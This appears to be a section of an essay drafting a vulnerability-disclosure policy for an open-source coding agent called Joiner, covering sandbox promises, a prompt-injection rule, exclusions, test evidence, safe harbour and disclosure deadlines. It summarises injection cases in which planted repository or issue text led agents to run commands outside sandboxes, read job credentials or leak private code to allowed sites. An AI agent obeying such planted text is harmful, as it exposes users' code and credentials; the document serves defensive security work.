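| Edit | P7. Joiner edits without asking only inside the project folder, and asks before every command. |
| Auto | P8. A command runs without approval only in the sandbox, which blocks the user's credentials, writes outside the project and network addresses that the user has not allowed. |
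| Pipeline | P9. The sandbox limits in P8 apply, and Joiner refuses anything that would need approval. |
| | P10. Joiner can open a pull request but cannot merge it or push to a protected branch. Commands cannot read the job's credentials. |

With numbers, a researcher can write "P3 failed in edit mode" instead of arguing about what a confirmation "normally" requires, to use GitHub's word. In the invented case from the earlier sections, the unapproved change to the build file would break P3 whether or not the developer had turned on automatic edits.

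P4 covers what happens when a check crashes, which most policies omit. The harness can either block the action or let it through. Apache Magpie states which of its components block actions and which let them through. The component that inspects shell commands lets them through if it crashes. Blocking is safer, but then a bug that crashes the check will also stop users' work.

P8 does not guarantee that data stays on the machine. A sandbox that filters by address cannot stop an agent from sending private code to an attacker's account on a site the user has allowed, such as the one hosting her repository. Magpie's and Smooth's documents state this limit.

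Clause 4 requires by far the most work. The maintainers must keep a sandbox working on every operating system they support and test each promise before each release. P3 also adds prompts for developers who often change build files, and people pay less attention as prompts accumulate. A project that cannot do this work should offer fewer modes. Copying the table without building the sandbox would mislead users more than having no policy.

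### The injection rule and the exclusions

> *Clause 5, prompt injection.* Text that merely influences Joiner's model is not a vulnerability. An injection is a vulnerability if it makes Joiner break a promise in clause 4, regardless of how the text arrives or how often the attack works. In auto mode, a classifier also reviews commands, but we do not promise that it will stop every harmful one. We ask that you report its mistakes privately. We use these reports to improve the classifier, but we do not publish advisories about its mistakes.

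The rule is similar to GitHub's, but it uses a fixed list of promises instead of a general test of security impact. It has no minimum success rate, because an attacker who can file many issues can benefit from an attack that rarely works. Accepting classifier mistakes as useful reports, even when no advisory is issued, gives the maintainers examples to learn from.

The maintainers will have to turn down some reports of real harm and defend those decisions in public. They will also have to review classifier mistakes that lead to no advisory.

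> *Clause 6, exclusions.* We do not treat the following as vulnerabilities: (a) harm from an action the user approved after seeing an accurate prompt, because the user had the information and could refuse; (b) what an approved command does outside the sandbox, because it runs with the user's full permissions; (c) edits to unprotected project files in edit or auto mode, because those modes exist to allow them; (d) malicious code in a plugin the user installed, because plugins run as the user; and (e) false or offensive text from the model, because text alone changes nothing on the machine. If a promise and an exclusion conflict, the promise applies. If neither covers a serious flaw, we will explain our decision and update this policy.

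Apache Magpie checks its exclusions before its promises, and the first match decides the outcome, so a loosely worded exclusion can close a valid report. The project discovered this by applying a draft of its threat model to about 40 old issues, code changes and scanner alerts, without letting the known outcomes guide the result. Three passages in the draft would have led it to dismiss problems it had already fixed. One disclaimer, meant for advisory rules about shell commands, also covered rules about file edits that the harness enforces. The maintainers narrowed all three passages. Giving promises priority, as Joiner's policy does, makes such mistakes less harmful.

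The drawback is that maintainers can no longer close a report by pointing to a vague warning, and must write an explanation for each case that the list doesn't cover. OpenSSF recommends explaining every "working as intended" decision anyway, in case the team misunderstood the report.

### Evidence and permission to test

> *Clause 7, evidence.* Your report should include the promise that failed, steps to reproduce the failure, Joiner's version, the operating system, the mode, the sandbox settings, any plugins and connected tools, the exact model, and the user's request word for word. For an injection, you should run the test at least ten times with the planted text and ten times without it, and report every success and failure. If you cannot do that many runs, you may send what you have. You do not need to supply a fix or a severity score.

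Smooth's maintainers ask for a demonstration, the version, operating system details and the relevant policy file. They don't ask which model the reporter used or how many runs they made, although Smooth relies on a model to judge unfamiliar requests. Unlike OpenClaw's maintainers, they also don't ask for advice on a fix, and Joiner's clause leaves this out too.

Trial counts also tell the maintainers how much work it will take to check a report. If an attack succeeds with probability p on each independent run, the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is

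n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p), rounded up

An attack that works half the time needs 5 runs, one that works 20% of the time needs 14, and one that works 10% of the time needs 29. The maintainers pay the model fees for those runs and spend time on them. For an attack that rarely works, testing the harness directly will often take less money and time.

> *Clause 8, testing and safe harbour.* You may test Joiner on your own machine with your own accounts, private repositories and dummy credentials. You may plant text to steer the model. Do not test in this project's live repository or anyone else's. If a copy of the repository is not enough for your test, ask us first. Stop and tell us if you reach another person's data. We authorise good-faith research that follows these rules and will not take or support legal action over it. A disagreement about scope does not end this protection. We cannot make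 these promises on behalf of your model provider, your code host or a plugin's author.

The *Security Policy* of the Linux Foundation's Open Source Security Incident Response Team contains a similar promise in one sentence. Joiner's clause adds explicit permission to steer the model, which removes the doubt created by Anthropic's ban on adversarial testing of its models.

Making this promise takes little time, but a volunteer can commit only herself. If a company or foundation owns the project, it should approve the wording, and its lawyers may object to giving up the final decision on whether someone acted in good faith.

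### From the first reply to publication

> *Clause 9, response times.* We aim to reply within two business days and to tell you within ten whether we accept the report. We will then update you every two weeks.

These are the first two deadlines the Linux Foundation team sets itself. A reporter who knows them can tell a slow project from a lost email. To meet them, somebody must be available during holidays and when many reports arrive at once. Alpha-Omega, a fund that supports open-source security, reports that the Drupal web-publishing project handled 256 AI-assisted advisories in five months, about twelve a week, with the help of a grant. A single maintainer could not do that in her spare time. A company that earns money from Joiner in the EU would also have to meet the 24-hour deadline for exploited flaws, whatever its own policy says.

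> *Clause 10, routing.* If part of the problem lies in a model, a plugin or an MCP server, we will tell you. With your permission, we will send the details to its maker within five business days. We will still fix Joiner wherever it broke a promise.

The CNCF guide excludes flaws in dependencies. That would be a serious gap for an agent, because one attack can involve several suppliers. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from an industry group, distinguishes four groups: organisations that deploy agents, suppliers of tools and harnesses, third parties, and users. The last sentence of the clause prevents Joiner's maintainers from using that division to pass responsibility for a flaw in their own harness to someone else.

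Forwarding a report can take longer than fixing the problem. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that model developers often provide no clear way to get a jailbreak to the right team, and that its writers had to rely on personal contacts. A volunteer without such contacts should promise only to tell the researcher who else may be responsible.

> *Clause 11, advisories.* When a released version breaks a promise, we publish an advisory and request a CVE identifier, even if we have no complete fix. The advisory names the promise, the affected and fixed versions, the modes and models we tested, the success rate and what users should do, including whether to replace credentials. We credit reporters who want credit. We do not pay for reports.

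Some users cannot act without an official notice. In a forum thread about the Mindgard flaw, a Cursor customer said that most company security reviews will not accept press coverage in place of a vendor statement. *CVE-2026-50548*, a record republished by Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, shows that the usual format works for an agent flaw. It describes how Cursor's agent could change a setting so that the sandbox allowed writes outside the project, and it identifies version 3.0 as the fix.

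GitHub can assign the identifier for free. Measuring the success rate and testing the fix take more work, since a project's automatic tests may not run on GitHub's private copies. If there is only a partial fix, OpenSSF insists that the maintainers tell users what remains exposed. It also prefers documenting an unpatched flaw to saying nothing about it.

> *Clause 12, publication.* We aim to publish within 90 days of your report, and sooner if we can. If nobody has replied after 14 days, try the backup address and contact an outside coordinator such as CERT/CC. You may publish if nobody has replied 30 days after your first report, or if we later go 30 days without answering a request for an update. An automatic reply does not count. If attackers are already using the flaw, you may warn users at once.

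Without a date, the researcher has to guess when waiting has become pointless. The second condition matters because maintainers can reply once and then stop responding. According to The Hacker News, Mindgard asked for updates in February, March and April 2026 and heard nothing, while Cursor published advisories for other researchers' findings. If a maintainer is ill or on a long holiday, a flaw could become public before it is patched, so maintainers need someone to cover for them.

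> *Clause 13, changes.* This file is our only policy on what counts as a vulnerability. We list every change here with its date and reason. We judge your report by the version in force when you sent it, unless a later version is better for you.

OpenClaw changed its injection rule within months, and its trust page still conflicts with its SECURITY.md. A dated list of policy changes lets a researcher see which rule applied. It also prevents maintainers from closing a report under an exclusion they wrote in response to it. Each entry takes minutes, but the maintainers have to remember to review the policy when they add a mode or a tool. Apache Magpie lists such events as triggers for a revision, along with any report that exposes a gap.

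### What one volunteer can promise

| Clause | A single volunteer | A funded team |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Contact | Can keep it with one trusted backup | Can share the work on a rota |
| 2. Versions | Can keep it | Could also repair older releases |
| 3. Threat model | Can keep it | Can keep it |
| 4. Promises | Should limit it to the default mode | Can maintain sandboxes and test every mode |
| 5. Injection | Can keep the rule | Can also study classifier mistakes |
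| 6. Exclusions | Can keep it | Can also test the list on past reports |
| 7. Evidence | Can keep it, with few repeat runs | Can repeat tests on several models |
| 8. Testing | Can commit only herself | Can get the owner's legal approval |
| 9. Response times | Should allow seven days and promise no repair date | Can promise two and ten business days |
| 10. Routing | Should name the other party | Can forward the report |
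| 11. Advisories | Can keep it, with the reporter's success rate | Can measure the rate itself |
| 12. Publication | Can keep it, with some risk during absences | Can arrange cover |
| 13. Changes | Can keep it | Can keep it |

A volunteer could start with this version:

> Security policy, last changed 5 December 2026
>
> 1. Report vulnerabilities through the private form on the Security tab, or by email to the address in the README.
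> 2. I fix the latest release only.
> 3. Joiner trusts you and the settings you write. It does not trust repositories, issues, web pages or the model.
> 4. In the default mode, opening a repository runs nothing, and Joiner asks before every edit and command, describing each accurately.
> 5. The other modes are off by default and have no security guarantees. Use them only in a container or virtual machine.
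> 6. An injection is a vulnerability if it breaks line 4, but not if it only influences the model.
> 7. Send the version, mode, model, user's request, steps to reproduce, number of runs and number of successes.
> 8. Test only with your own accounts and dummy credentials. I will not take legal action over good-faith testing.
> 9. I work alone and aim to reply within seven days. If I have not replied after 30 days, you may publish.
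> 10. I publish an advisory for every confirmed vulnerability. I cannot pay for reports.

Line 5 is honest only if those modes are off by default. If the volunteer makes one the default, she has to promise something for it. Keeping the promise in line 4 also takes real work on the harness, so a project whose prompts are unreliable should remove that promise and tell users to isolate the agent in every mode.

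### Five past reports under the draft

The table shows how the full policy would have treated five reports from earlier sections if each product had made Joiner's promises.

| Report | Result |
|---|---|
| Manifold on Cursor's worktrees | A vulnerability under P1 and P8. The fix for the trust prompt would not have closed it, because the command still ran outside the sandbox. |
| Mindgard on Cursor's Windows editor | A vulnerability under P1. Mindgard could have published in March 2026, 30 days after its unanswered request of 16 February. |
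| The OpenCode report on settings that start MCP servers | A vulnerability under P1, because the settings came with the repository and the user had not agreed to them. |
| AI Now on automatic modes in Claude Code and Codex | No advisory if the program had stayed inside auto mode's sandbox, since only the classifier would have failed. A vulnerability if the program ran outside it. |
| Comment and Control on Anthropic's review agent | A vulnerability under P10, with an advisory and a CVE identifier even without a complete fix. |

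The Manifold result would have changed most for users. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Cursor published no advisory and did not list the repaired build in its July changelog. Clause 11 would have required a notice stating which part was repaired and which remained open. Clause 3 would also have ruled out Cursor's defence against Mindgard that customers decide which repositories to bring in.

In the AI Now case, the sandbox matters more than the policy. Joiner's policy allows for classifier mistakes because another limit should contain them. If a maker used the same clause for an automatic mode without a sandbox, it would promise its users nothing.

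Under clause 5, Anthropic's explanation in the Comment and Control case would have mattered less. According to the researcher's account on ThreatCluster, the company said its agent "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". The maintainers would still be responsible for a command that read the job's credentials, whatever text led the agent to run it.

These results are weaker evidence than Magpie's test. Joiner's promises were written after the outcomes were known, and four of the five reports had attracted attention because the maker's response looked doubtful. Joiner also promises more than some of these products did. A project that adopts the policy should test it on its own closed reports by hiding the original decisions and asking someone else to apply the clauses.

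### The two clauses most open to dispute

The first is the part of clause 5 that excludes the classifier's mistakes. A researcher could object that users rely on the classifier, and that P8 leaves it as the only protection against private code going to an attacker's account on an allowed site. The best alternative makes one specific promise:

> In auto mode, the classifier blocks commands that send private code to a recipient the user has not approved. A mistake is a vulnerability if it occurs in at least 5 of 20 runs with the current version and default settings.

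This would cover a serious harm that the sandbox misses, but the threshold is arbitrary. An attack that succeeds in 5 of 20 runs could have a true success rate anywhere from about 11% to 47%, so two equally dangerous attacks could fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Joiner's original wording is better as long as the sandbox works and the documentation warns about allowed sites. The alternative is better for a product whose automatic mode has no sandbox, because the classifier is the main limit on the agent.

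The other is the 30-day limit in clause 12. Smooth's maintainers and the Linux Foundation team both use 90 days as their normal period, although neither sets a separate limit for cases in which nobody replies. A volunteer could reasonably ask for more protection against a badly timed illness:

> If nobody has replied after 30 days, you may publish the name of the affected feature and advice on how users can protect themselves. Please withhold the steps for reproducing the attack until day 45.

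That would suit a flaw users can avoid by switching a feature off, but Joiner's code is public, and attackers may be able to work out the rest from the notice. OpenSSF thinks withholding details helps for a few days at most, and often not at all. The extra 15 days also wouldn't get the flaw fixed if the maintainers are still absent. The original 30-day rule is therefore the better default, and a researcher who knows that a volunteer is ill can still wait longer.
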